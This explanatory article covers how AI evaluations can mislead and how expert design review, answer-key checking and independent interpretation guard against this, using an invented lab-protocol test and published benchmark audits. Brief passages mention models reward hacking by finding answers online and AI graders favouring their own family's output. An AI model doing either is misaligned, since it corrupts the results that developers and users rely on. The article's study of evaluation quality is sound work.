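# Expert review of AI evaluation designs and independent interpretation of their results

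## How an evaluation result can mislead

An AI evaluation is a test or set of tests that measures what an AI model can do or tends to do. Developers run evaluations before releasing a model, governments use them to judge risks, and buyers use the results to choose products. Much can depend on those results. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for example, the company treated its three new models as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and put corresponding safeguards in place.

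A result can mislead if the test does not measure what it is named for, or if people take the result to mean more or less than it shows. Two practices address these problems. In a design review, specialists in the tested subject check what the evaluation measures before anyone reads the results. In independent interpretation, someone other than the designer decides what the results show.

Both practices rest on a distinction from psychology between the construct, which is the ability or tendency that an evaluation should measure, and the score, which is the number it produces. Construct validity is the degree to which the evaluation measures its construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that people who use AI want to know whether a system can do mathematics and care little about its score on any one test. Designers often do not examine whether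 the score reflects the construct. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) and *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) report that Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles on benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) and found that more than half of the benchmarks used a contested definition of their construct or did not define it.

### An invented example

The following test is invented. No company built it, and all its numbers are made up.

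A company wants to know whether its model can find errors in laboratory protocols, the step-by-step instructions that scientists and technicians follow at the bench. Its evaluation team collects 300 protocols and plants one error in some of them. Each protocol is one item, or question, in the evaluation. The model must either name the faulty step or say that the protocol is sound, and a program compares its reply with an answer key.

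The team also sets a threshold, which is a result chosen in advance as the point where someone draws a conclusion or requires a safeguard. The team sets it at 80%, or 240 right answers, and takes it to mean "as good as a trained technician". The model gets 246 right, or 82%. The company announces that its model matches a trained technician, and a laboratory manager who reads the announcement starts using the model to check protocols in place of staff.

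The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes a real test of this kind, BioLP-bench, in which a model must find mistakes that would make an experiment fail while ignoring harmless changes.

### From the construct to the decision

*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance from the US standards institute NIST, divides the work into three stages: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. A finer division into seven steps shows more clearly where things go wrong: construct, items, conditions of the run, scoring, score, claim and decision.

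The designer first has to decide which ability to measure, known as the construct. "Finding errors in protocols", for example, could mean spotting contradictions in a text or foreseeing that an experiment will fail, and a model may do one well and the other badly. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), warns that the wish to automate grading can lead evaluators to measure whatever a machine can score easily.

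An evaluation's items can leave out part of the construct, or a model can answer them using some other skill. Planted errors illustrate the difficulty. For the biology benchmark *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), experts were instructed to plant errors that would cause an unambiguous negative result, but errors in everyday protocols may be less clear. *LabCompiler* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested one system on 2,000 protocols with planted defects and on 259 with errors that teams in iGEM, a synthetic biology competition, had made on their own. The system named the right type of error in 66.9% of the planted cases and 54.4% of the natural ones. The gap nearly disappeared for a version of the system that had first stored lessons from practice protocols, which scored 77.6% and 76.8%. A designer who has only planted errors cannot tell whether the gap for a given system is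 large or small.

The conditions of the run (the prompts, tools, time and settings the model gets) determine the quality of the elicitation, which is the effort made to draw out the model's best performance. Weak elicitation makes a model look less able than it is, while tuning the prompts on the same items used for the final score makes it look more able. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) reported that relabelling the answer options from (A) to (1), or adding a space, could shift accuracy on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, by about 5%. Larger changes of format have much bigger effects. Laurent and colleagues found accuracy 26 to 46 points lower on their new benchmark than on its predecessor, and attributed this to more realistic tasks, in which models write out answers and often have to find the source material themselves. A model may also find the answers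 online, which is a form of reward hacking (getting credit by exploiting a flaw in the task or its scoring instead of doing the task).

Scoring can fail because the answer key is wrong or because the grader is. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester et al., 2025) distinguishes the people who label the right answers before the test from those who judge the model's output afterwards. In the protocol test, the labels are more likely to be wrong, because a step that differs from the published version may be a good alternative. When an AI model does the grading, the framework recommends using one from outside the tested model's family, since models can favour their own output. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal et al., 2026) instead used one of the nine tested models as its grader, though a check with a second grader found no significant difference.

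A score can also look impressive when there is nothing to compare it with. *BioPRM* (Shao, Ling and colleagues, 2026) presents a real test of error-finding in biological protocols, with 11,701 steps of which 1,342 were wrong. Calling every step correct would score 88.5%. GPT-6-luna, which read the protocols, scored 88.3% and reported errors in 43% of the protocols that had none. The invented test could have the same problem. If 240 of its 300 protocols were sound, a program that always answered "sound" would reach the threshold.

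Chance also affects the result. For a proportion *p* of right answers on *n* items, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which for 82% and 300 items is about 2.2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from roughly 78% to 86%, if the items are roughly a random sample of the protocols in question. Another 300 protocols of the same kind could easily put the model below 80%. NIST researchers used a statistical model to estimate the accuracy of 22 language models beyond the specific items in three benchmarks. Keller, Steed and Bergman note in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* that some reports of benchmark results omit error bars.

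The further a claim goes beyond the score, the more support it needs. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) give the example of a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. That is reasonable evidence that it can also solve textbook problems in linear algebra, but weak evidence that it reasons like a human expert. In their view, a test can be valid only for a given claim, not in general.

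Getting 246 answers right doesn't show that a model is "as good as a trained technician", partly because no technician took the test. Human scores can be surprising. For OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience answered 108 open-ended questions about faulty protocols. The median expert scored 42%, and the experts' consensus answers scored 54%. On questions that hard, a model scoring 82% would be far better than a technician. But a technician might score 98% on easy questions, and a model scoring 82% on those would be a poor substitute.

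Finally, as Salaudeen and colleagues point out, even a perfect measurement can lead to a bad decision if the threshold does not fit the use or the consequences of mistakes. The laboratory manager needs to know what the 54 wrong answers were, because false alarms waste some time, while missed errors may ruin experiments or hurt someone. Both kinds of mistake count the same toward a round-number threshold like 80%. For another troubleshooting test, OpenAI instead set its indicative threshold at the 80th-percentile expert's score, which was only 36.4%.

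### Two sources of error

Some of these faults are bugs. Many others come from what the designer does not know or from what the designer hopes or expects to find.

An evaluation result can mislead, first, because the people who build AI evaluations often know more about AI than about the subject they are testing. The team in the example might plant an error by changing an incubation temperature to 300 °C, which even a reader with no laboratory training would catch. Or it might delete a washing step that working technicians regard as optional, so that the answer key marks a correct reply as wrong. This can happen even if nobody on the team is careless or biased. Statistics will not expose the problem, because, as *EvalSafetyGap* observes, a benchmark can give the same score repeatedly and still miss much of its construct. Finding the problem takes someone who has done the laboratory work.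 The main job of design review is to ask that person before the run, which is the best time because the team can still change the items.

Expectations and stakes can affect the later step of interpreting the result, when it is ambiguous. A score of 82% is ambiguous if its interval extends down to 78% and there is no technician's score to compare it with. A team that hopes to sell a laboratory assistant has a strong incentive to call that score a pass. If the score had been 78%, the same team might have looked for unfair test items. But if crossing 80% obliged the company to add expensive safeguards, its staff would have a reason to emphasize the lower end of the interval.

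Anthropic tested its models with BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes whose bias score runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no bias. Some models scored 0, and the staff felt optimistic about their progress. Then a colleague who had helped to develop BBQ asked whether they had checked that the models were answering the questions at all. The models were not, and a model that avoids answering gets the same score as an unbiased one. The staff had seen the good score and not looked further. A specialist on stereotypes who read the questions beforehand would probably have missed this, since nothing was wrong with the questions. The main job of independent interpretation is to catch errors of this sort.

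Expert design review and independent interpretation cannot replace each other. Design reviewers usually finish before there is a result, so they cannot see whether the team later drops awkward items, reports the best of several runs or overstates the result in its announcement. An independent interpreter sees all that but starts from a finished test. A statistician with no stake in the result might insist on the confidence interval, ask for a human baseline and reduce the claim to "the model answered 246 of these 300 items correctly". But without knowledge of cell culture, the statistician could still miss that half of the planted errors were absurd.

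Design review and independent interpretation can catch some of the same problems. A technician reviewing the design may object to the phrase "as good as a trained technician" before it appears in a press release, and an interpreter who reads the individual answers may find a flawed item. But removing an item once the results are in is awkward, because everyone already knows whether removing it lifts the score over the threshold.

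### Who does what

Five roles are involved, and one person or team often holds several of them.

| Role | Job in the invented test | Often shared with |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | Chooses the construct, plants the errors, writes the answer key, sets the scoring | The person who runs the test, and the interpreter |
| Domain expert | Checks from bench experience whether the items and the key are right | Nobody: the role often stays empty |
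| Person who runs the test | Writes the prompts, picks the settings, collects the answers | The designer |
| Independent interpreter | Decides what 246 right answers show | The designer, in which case the interpretation is not independent |
| Decision maker | Decides whether the model replaces the technician | In company safety tests, management at the firm that built the model |

Keller and colleagues, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, write that researchers and developers typically evaluate AI with little involvement from outsiders, including subject experts. Sivakumar and colleagues' benchmark is an exception in that at least two scientists with a relevant PhD and three years' experience reviewed every task. However, the team at the software company Benchling that built the test also ran it and interpreted the scores, with no similar separate check on the interpretation.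 Similarly, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to draw on subject expertise when they choose a test, but its guide does not cover the interpretation of results.

OpenAI split the roles differently for its gpt-oss models. It wrote some of its biological risk questions with an outside firm, Gryphon Scientific, used both internal and external testing, and had a small group of outside experts review its method of retraining the larger model to mimic misuse. Its own Safety Advisory Group then reviewed the testing and concluded that the larger model fell short of the "High" level. Outsiders helped with the design and testing, but a group within the company that wanted to release the model decided what the results showed.

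In the BBQ case, one of the test's own designers caught the mistake. The people who misread the score had not written the questions, but they had hopes for the models. A stake in the result can therefore distort people's interpretation even when they had no part in designing the test. When a company writes a test for its own model, the designer usually has that stake too.

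## Having specialists review what a test measures

A design review starts from the claim the designer hopes to make from the results, such as "this model finds errors in laboratory protocols as well as a trained technician does". Domain experts then judge whether any score on the planned test could support that claim, which they can do without access to the model.

### How often designers leave the link unexplained

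In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well designers of published benchmarks connect their tests to the abilities they want to measure. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search left 2,189, and the language model GPT-4o mini cut these to 522. Then 29 specialists reviewed articles close to their own fields, kept 445 and answered 21 questions about each. The questions covered how the article defined the ability, where the test items came from, how the designers scored the answers and what evidence they gave for their claims.

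About 78% of the articles defined what they measured, but 48% of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12% took all their items from readily available datasets. Of the benchmarks, 32% compared models with a human baseline, and 16% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results. Only 53% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measured the intended ability.

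One of their examples is a limitation that a specialist, such as a mathematics teacher, would know about without running any tests. Some benchmarks reuse problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition that does not allow calculators. The people who set such an exam choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score does not predict how well it will handle larger numbers.

However, the reviewers in this study were experts in AI, and they judged what the articles reported. Their figures measure how often designers left the link between test and ability unexplained, not how many of the tests a doctor, lawyer or technician would have rejected. The reviewers also disagreed fairly often. For 46 articles that two people read, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

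Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, each with a checklist. They say designers should define the ability precisely, state which parts of it they have left out and measure its components separately. Designers should also control for unrelated skills, such as following a strict output format, and choose items that represent the whole range of the task. If they reuse an old dataset, they should report its weaknesses and compare scores on the old and new versions. Designers can do much of this alone, but they need someone who does the work in practice to judge whether a definition fits it.

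Official guidance calls for less than this kind of review. NIST lists the mismatch between what benchmarks measure and claims about a model's capabilities among the open problems of AI measurement. It wrote its January 2026 draft guidance mainly for technical staff, and it suggests that automated benchmarks may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources. Organisations short of expertise are also the least likely to notice that a benchmark does not fit their purpose.

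In its July 2026 guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science repeats the Bean checklist for defining a construct almost word for word, and advises evaluators to inspect items by hand where possible. When a benchmark is related to the ability of interest but does not measure it directly, the Network recommends using subject experts, use cases and threat models (accounts of who might misuse a model, and how) to build evidence for the connection. But deciding whether a benchmark measures an ability directly also takes subject knowledge, and an evaluator who wrongly decides that it does will not realise that the advice to consult an expert applies. The guidance does not cover how to interpret results, build new tests, or assess whether a model can do specialised tasks at a professional level.

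### Choosing the reviewers

The claim determines who should be on the panel. The invented protocol test compares a model with a technician, so the panel needs people who currently work as technicians. A professor who hasn't done laboratory work for ten years is a poor substitute. A laboratory manager would also be useful, because managers know which errors reach the bench and what their consequences are. A test of dangerous capabilities needs people who understand how the harmful activity works in practice and where it usually fails.

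Specialists often know their field but not language models. They may assume, as they would of a student, that a model that recites a procedure correctly can also apply it. They may also miss problems that human exams don't have. For example, language models are sensitive to small changes in wording, so Bean and colleagues suggest including variations of the same question. The designer can deal with this by briefing the panel on common ways models fail and by adding one reviewer who has run evaluations. That reviewer should not vote on questions of laboratory practice.

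How many reviewers a team needs depends on what it will do with their answers. One technician is enough to point out that a planted error is absurd, but a team that plans to count votes needs more. If four reviewers each tossed a coin, they would all approve an item 6.3% of the time; with five, the figure is 3.1%. Five is therefore the smallest panel whose unanimous approval passes the usual 5% significance test. If the protocols cover cell culture, sequencing and chemistry, five people in total will be too few, because perhaps only one or two of them can judge any given item.

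Experts are scarce and expensive, but they can review a random sample instead of reading every item. If a tenth of a test's 300 protocols share a fault that a technician would notice, a random sample of 30 has only about a 4% chance of containing none of them. Reading a sample will expose common faults but miss rare ones. A team that can find only two suitable experts should still ask them, and should report their comments without any voting statistics.

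### What to give them and what to ask

The panel needs the claim in writing and the use case or threat model behind it. Without these, reviewers can judge only whether the items look like sensible biology questions, which most items do. Reviewers also need the answer key or the rubric (the written rules for grading answers that have no single correct form), the threshold, and a sample of items. The designer should draw the sample at random, because a hand-picked one would show reviewers the team's best work, and should explain how the team wrote the remaining items.

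Four questions cover most of what the panel can contribute. The answers below are invented, like the test.

| Question | What a technician might answer | What the designer could change |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the right ability? | "Most of our mistakes come from adapting a protocol to our own equipment. These are all published texts." | Add adapted protocols, or limit the claim to published ones |
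| What is missing? | "Every error sits in one step. Ours often come from two steps that clash." | Add errors that a reader can find only by comparing steps |
| Is success here necessary or sufficient for the real task? | "I couldn't do the job without this, but I also have to work out how to fix the problem." | Add a repair task, or drop the comparison with a technician |
| What would you do instead? | "Look at the supplier's data sheet and ask a colleague." | Give the model the data sheet, and let technicians use it when they take the test for comparison |

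The question about necessity and sufficiency deserves the most time, because the answer determines which results will be informative. If the tested skill is necessary for the real task, a low score is evidence that the model cannot do the task. If the skill is sufficient, a high score is evidence that the model can do it. Many skills, including error-finding in the table, are necessary but not sufficient. A low score on that test would be a good reason not to use the model in the laboratory, but a high score would not show that the model can replace anyone who works there.

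Conclusions drawn from safety evaluations often depend on whether the tested ability is necessary for causing harm. Suppose a model fails a set of difficult theoretical questions, and the company that built it wants to conclude that it is not dangerous. The conclusion holds only if a person would need that theory to do harm with the model's help. Someone with practical experience may know that people in the field get by without it, in which case the low score is not reassuring.

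Reviewers should also say whether the threshold suits the intended use. A technician may consider 80% far too low for protocols involving toxic chemicals but adequate for a first check of a student's homework. The designer then answers each objection in writing, by changing the test, narrowing the claim or explaining why neither is necessary.

### Separate ratings, then discussion

Each reviewer should fill in the form alone before the panel meets. If they start by talking, the most senior person may speak first, and the others may never mention their doubts. Reviewers can revise their ratings after the discussion, and the designer should keep both sets of ratings and the reasons for any change.

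Discussion does not reliably produce agreement, though. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used this procedure to collect judgements of proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals from 1 to 5, with four reading each. They scored alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair, so partners could not raise the figure just by persuading each other.

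Across all judgements, agreement was 53% before the discussion and 49% after it, about what chance would produce. Agreement rose only where researchers reported strong confidence, from 59% to 68%. Those two figures come from only 76 and 65 comparisons, so the nine-point difference could easily be luck. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because somebody had misread the text.

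The researchers gave their first ratings at a rate of 15 proposals in 90 minutes, or six minutes each. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post about *TASTE* doubted that the set-up allowed a considered opinion. A design review can easily do better by giving reviewers fewer items and more time to read them.

A review can be useful even when the experts disagree. If three technicians from university laboratories think that skipping a written record is harmless, and three from a drug company call it a serious error, the designer has learned that "finding errors" means different things in the two workplaces. Averaging the six opinions would hide this difference. The team can instead drop such items, score them separately or restrict the claim to one kind of laboratory.

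### Turning the ratings into numbers

Test developers in psychology and nursing have standard ways of summarising expert ratings. The industrial psychologist C. H. Lawshe published the content validity ratio in 1975. According to Wilson, Pan and Schumsky (2012), in *Recalculation of the Critical Values for Lawshe's Content Validity Ratio*, Lawshe was responding to civil rights legislation and court cases in the United States, which had made the content of employment tests a legal matter. Each expert rates an item as "essential", "useful, but not essential" or "not necessary". If *n* of *N* experts choose "essential", then

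content validity ratio = (*n* − *N*/2) / (*N*/2)

The ratio is 1 if everyone finds the item essential, 0 if exactly half do and −1 if nobody does.

Nurse researchers usually report the item content validity index, which is the share of experts who rate an item as relevant, *n*/*N*. Polit, Beck and Owen (2007), in *Is the CVI an acceptable indicator of content validity?*, recommend it as easy to compute and understand, but point out that it makes no allowance for chance. Their correction uses the probability *c* that exactly *n* of *N* experts would approve the item if each tossed a coin:

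*c* = *N*! / (*n*! (*N* − *n*)!) × (1/2)^*N*

corrected index = (*n*/*N* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

Suppose six reviewers look at one item from the protocol test and five approve it. To compare the two schemes, we can treat each approval as a rating of "essential" in Lawshe's scheme and "relevant" in the other.

- The content validity ratio is (5 − 3)/3 = 0.67.
- The item content validity index is 5/6 = 0.83.
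- The probability *c* is 6/64 = 0.094, so the corrected index is (0.833 − 0.094)/(1 − 0.094) = 0.82.

This result is excellent under Polit and colleagues' rule, which requires a corrected index above 0.74, but the item fails under Lawshe's rule. Ayre and Scally (2014), in *Critical values for Lawshe's content validity ratio*, calculated how many experts must approve an item before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, using a 5% limit. With six experts, all six must approve, because coin tosses would produce five or more approvals 11% of the time. A panel of eight needs seven approvals, a panel of ten needs nine, and a panel of twenty needs fifteen.

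Wilson and colleagues tried to correct Lawshe's original table, but Ayre and Scally found that Wilson's group had misread the output of a spreadsheet function. The error set the required number of votes one too low for every panel size from 5 to 40, so the item with five votes out of six would have been accepted. A report that calls an item "validated by experts" should therefore give the number of votes and the rule for accepting the item.

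The corrections for chance also assume that experts who know nothing would approve half of all items. Real reviewers may approve more than half. If they approved nine items in ten regardless of content, 89% of items would get at least five votes out of six, and each of those items would have a corrected index of 0.82 or more.

High average relevance ratings don't show whether a test leaves out part of its subject. Wilson and colleagues distinguish between whether each item fits the subject and whether the items together cover all of it. All six reviewers could vote that each of the 300 protocols is relevant, even if none of the protocols contained a timing error. Asking reviewers the open question "what is missing?" can reveal such a gap. Votes on relevance also don't establish that the answer key is right.

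Experts can also share a blind spot. Six technicians who trained in the same laboratory may all accept the same bad habit, and their unanimous vote is then much weaker evidence than the formula implies, because the formula treats them as six independent judges. Recruiting from different institutions helps, as does checking the test against something other than opinion. When Li and colleagues compared planted errors with errors that student teams had made, they found a difference in one system's performance that a panel could hardly have estimated by reading the items.

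### Why the review comes before the results

Once a test has been scored, a few objections to its items can reverse the result. Suppose the model in the protocol test had got 234 of 300 items right, or 78%, which is below the 80% threshold. It would have failed 66 items, and somebody could probably find eight among them to criticise. If the team decided that those eight were unfair and removed them, the score would become 234 out of 292, or 80.1%, and the model would pass.

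Removing items can also turn a pass into a fail. With 246 right answers the model passes, but removing 31 items that it got right leaves 215 out of 269, or 79.9%. A critic who thinks the model is overrated would look for faults in the items it got right.

All of these objections could be correct, but the review is still biased because a disappointed team reads the failed items closely and leaves the others alone. The items the model got right may contain just as many faults. Reviewers who work before the run cannot make this mistake because they do not know which items the model will fail.

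Some decisions are hard to make without seeing any answers. For example, a rubric for open-ended questions may omit a good kind of answer that nobody expected. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science accepts that evaluators may need to refine rubrics after seeing early outputs, and asks them to document what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. A team can avoid most of the bias from such changes by using an older model's answers to practice items that won't count toward the score.

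### How a working team used its experts

Few studies describe what happens when developers and subject experts work together. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes one such project at a private American university, where three developers worked with consultants from the university's teaching centre to build a chatbot that advises lecturers on teaching. One researcher spent 12 weeks as a member of the team, observed the work for about 71 hours, read the team's messages and interviewed both developers and consultants.

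The team wanted the consultants to write model conversations to train the chatbot and judge its answers. It could not get enough of them, so it found other ways to collect conversations and supplemented the consultants' material with artificial data. The team and the consultants wrote the evaluation criteria together. To judge the chatbot's answers, the team combined the consultants' opinions with its own and with scores from a language model.

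The consultants grew tired of repetitive tasks. Some found it hard to design evaluation criteria because they knew little about AI, and some worried about what would happen to their professional knowledge once it became training data. They took part anyway because they trusted the institution, believed in the project's purpose and wanted to shape a tool that their community would use.

This was one small team developing a product, with willing experts at the same university. A company that approaches outside virologists about a safety test cannot count on the same goodwill. But the team's difficulties suggest some precautions. Reviewers should get a short and varied set of items. The designer should draft the criteria, because experts will find it easier to criticise a draft than to write one from nothing. The team should also say beforehand whether it will use the reviewers' comments to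 train a model. Otherwise an expert may hold back the practical details that make the review useful.

The project that Szymanski and colleagues observed also gives a reason to ask what developers mean by "expert input." Its material came from consultants, developers and a model, and all of it could end up in an evaluation whose description mentions experts.

### Could statistics or AI reviewers replace the panel?

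Designers might hope to avoid the cost of specialist review by testing construct validity with data alone. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* describes a statistical method that estimates a few underlying abilities from many benchmark scores. Psychologists have long used similar methods on human tests, but when researchers applied them to language models, the main "ability" they found seemed to be little more than a measure of the models' size. The new method assumes that size is one influence on a model's abilities, and that those abilities produce its scores, with some measurement error. On results from a public leaderboard, it removed the misleading factor and predicted scores on benchmarks outside the original data better than an existing method based on size and performance trends.

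This kind of analysis is a valuable addition to expert review because a panel could not have discovered that a test of "reasoning" mostly tracks model size. It cannot replace a design review, because it needs scores from many models on many tests, and a new test has none. Someone also has to decide what the estimated abilities are. If every benchmark in the collection uses tidy published protocols, their scores may agree closely and still be weak evidence of how well a model handles a protocol covered in a technician's handwritten notes.

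AI reviewers are a more direct substitute, since a model can read a test design before anyone runs it. *TASTE* provides some evidence on how well they would judge it. From the ratings described above, Baig and colleagues selected 92 pairs of research proposals in which one researcher had a confident preference, and asked models to pick the preferred proposal in each. They estimate that experienced researchers would choose correctly 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 60%, and most of the others were close to chance. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by roughly ten percentage points either way, so the models are hard to rank. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with the researchers.

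Each proposal answered a question about AI safety, and the instructions told judges not to focus on how well it did so. When both proposals in a pair answered the same question, the models' explanations suggested that they still based 42% of their predictions on how well the proposals answered it. Fable 5 got 69% right on the 74 pairs with different questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter right on the 18 pairs with the same question. Removing the question improved the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. An AI reviewer with the same habit might approve an item because it matches the designer's description of the test, when it should be questioning that description.

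*TASTE* covers research proposals rather than test designs, and models may be much better at spotting a factual error in a protocol than at predicting which project a researcher will like. It also treats the researchers' preferences as the right answer, so a model would lose marks for detecting something they had all missed. The results are a reason not to let a model approve a design alone, but models can still help with the review. A model can read all 300 items, list duplicates and ambiguous wording, and suggest topics that the test leaves out, so that the experts can spend their limited time on the doubtful cases. Bean and colleagues divided their own work in a similar way. GPT-4o mini did the first screening, the team checked its choices against human ones on a sample of 50 articles, and specialists read everything that remained.

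## Checking the items, the answers and the scoring

A panel can approve the design of a test whose answer key is full of mistakes. Reviewers who read a question with its answer beside it may accept an answer that they would never have reached on their own. Experts have to solve the items themselves to find errors in the key, and somebody has to mark a sample of the model's answers by hand to find errors in the scoring.

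### Solving the items without the key

In the invented protocol test, a technician would get a protocol without the key and either name the faulty step or call the protocol sound. The technician would also say whether the item is clear enough to have a single right answer. If the technician's answer matches the key, the item stays. If not, another technician solves the same item, then compares the first technician's answer with the key's without knowing which is which. The team then corrects the key, rewrites the item or drops it, and records what it did.

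The extra technician is needed because experts make mistakes too. Suppose 45 of the 300 keys are wrong and a technician answers 90% of items correctly. The technician will disagree with nearly all of the 45 wrong keys, but also with about 26 of the 255 right ones. More than a third of the disputes would come from the technician's errors, and a team that changed the key after every dispute would add about 26 new mistakes.

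David Rein and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this check in 2023 to build GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. An expert in the field answered each question and commented on it, the writer revised it, and another expert answered the new version. Three skilled people from other fields also tried each question. They could search the web freely and spent more than half an hour per question on average. The experts got 65% right, or 74% after Rein and colleagues discounted clear mistakes that the experts recognised afterwards. The non-experts got 34%, compared with 25% for guessing. That gap was good evidence that the questions required specialist knowledge and not just skill at searching.

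Specialists answering GPQA questions in their own fields disagreed with the answer key on about a third of them, and many of those disagreements were the specialists' own mistakes. One specialist's objection is therefore a good reason to recheck a question, but not enough to change the key.

### Choosing how much to check

Checking every item gives the team a corrected answer key, so it can rescore the model. A random sample takes less time to check but only gives an estimate of how many answers in the key are wrong. At half an hour per item, one technician would need 150 hours for all 300 protocols and 30 hours for a sample of 60. A team can start with the sample and check the rest if the estimated error rate is high enough to affect its conclusion.

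The cheapest way to use two experts is to send the second one only the items where the first disagreed with the answer key, but this misses any item where the first expert gave the same wrong answer that is in the key. Having both experts solve every item independently will catch some of those errors and show how often qualified people agree.

How well reviewers agree depends on what the team asks them. In *Assessing multiple-choice question quality in internal medicine*, three experts rated 85 exam questions. They agreed fairly well on whether a question was negatively worded, with a kappa of 0.75 (kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement). But kappa was only 0.12 for the kind of thinking each question required, and all three gave the same answer for just 11 questions. "Is this key correct?" is a better question for an item check than "Is this a good item?", and a team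 that asks the vaguer question will need more reviewers.

Experts who check answer keys should normally be able to look things up, as technicians do at work. A closed-book check is useful for finding out what a trained person knows without help. An expert who searches, however, may find the same web page that the designer copied a mistake from, or may ask an AI model and bring its errors into the key. The designer should ask checkers to list their sources and to work without AI, at least until they have committed to an answer.

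### What a sample of 60 can show

Suppose a technician and a second expert check 60 randomly chosen protocols and find 9 wrong keys. The estimated error rate is 9/60, or 15%. For a small sample, a good 95% interval comes from Wilson's formula, in which *p* is the observed share, *n* is the sample size and *z* is 1.96:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

This gives about 8% to 26%, or between 24 and 78 wrong keys in the whole test. (The true interval is a little narrower, because the sample is a fifth of the test.)

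If none of the 60 sampled answer keys is wrong, the overall error rate could still be as high as about 5%. At that rate, the chance of finding no errors in 60 keys is 0.95^60, or 4.6%, so a clean sample only barely rules it out at the 95% confidence level. For other sample sizes, dividing 3 by the number of items checked gives the approximate upper limit at the same confidence level.

Wrong keys lower the highest score that a model can earn. The table assumes that a correct answer never matches a wrong key.

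| Share of keys that are wrong | Score of a flawless model | Accuracy on the other items needed to reach 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 80% |
| 5% | 95% | 84% |
| 8% | 92% | 87% |
| 15% | 85% | 94% |
| 26% | 74% | Out of reach |

With 15% of the keys wrong, a model must get 94% of the sound items right to reach a threshold the team described as "80% right". The test is therefore much stricter than it looks if the company wants to show that its model is good enough for the laboratory. The same errors are a serious problem when the aim is to show that a model is too weak to be dangerous, because a very capable model could fall below the threshold.

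Wrong keys can also raise a model's score. If the key calls a harmless change an error, a model that makes the same mistake gets credit. The model in the example scored 246. If it matched none of the 45 wrong keys, it got 246 of the 255 sound items right, or 96%. If it matched all 45, it got only 201 right, or 79%. The sample alone can't show where in this range the model lies. A team that finds 15% wrong keys therefore has to check the remaining items before it can say how good the model is.

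### Wrong answers in widely used tests

Some published benchmarks have error rates of this size. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 5,700 questions, 100 from each of the 57 subjects in the multiple-choice test MMLU. The experts checked whether the question and its options were clear, whether exactly one option was correct, and whether that option matched the answer key. They confirmed errors by finding the question's original source where they could.

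Gema and colleagues estimated that 6.5% of all MMLU questions had errors, but in virology the figure was 57%. A low average error rate therefore doesn't show that the score for any one subject is reliable. A third of the virology questions had the wrong answer in the key, and others were unclear or had several correct options. For one question, the answer marked correct was to send the American army to West Africa to prevent Ebola outbreaks. Many of the questions with wrong keys were easy, so the researchers suspected that something had gone wrong when the designers extracted the questions from a textbook.

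The errors also changed the ranking of models. Llama 3.1 405B scored 57% and came 16th on the full set of virology questions, but scored 93% and tied for first place on the questions without errors. These models are now obsolete, but some of the errors carried over into MMLU-Pro, a harder successor, because its designers reused questions from the original test.

A larger dispute followed over Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very difficult questions from many fields. According to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), reviewers did not have to verify an answer fully if doing so would take more than five minutes. In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, published an audit of the chemistry and biology questions. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that the audit used an AI agent and independent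 experts to check 321 text-only questions. Published research directly contradicted around 30% of the answers and supported around 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder gives a more exact figure for the contradicted answers in its headline, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

The makers revised their paper in response. They had audited samples of 200 questions and reported that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers. For biology, chemistry and health, Phan and colleagues estimated that about 18% of answers were disputed, or 25% if one reviewer's dissent was enough to count an answer as disputed.

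The rule for counting dissent can easily produce a difference of that size. If three reviewers each independently object to 10% of good answers, at least one will object to 27% of those answers, but a majority will object to only 3%. Anyone who quotes an error rate for a test should say how many people checked each item and how many had to object. Even the makers' lower figures are high enough to matter, though, and an independent check of another subject found a similar rate. *The Answer Is Not the Argument (2026)* reports a close review of 99 physics questions from the exam, which found 16 reference answers that were wrong or physically impossible.

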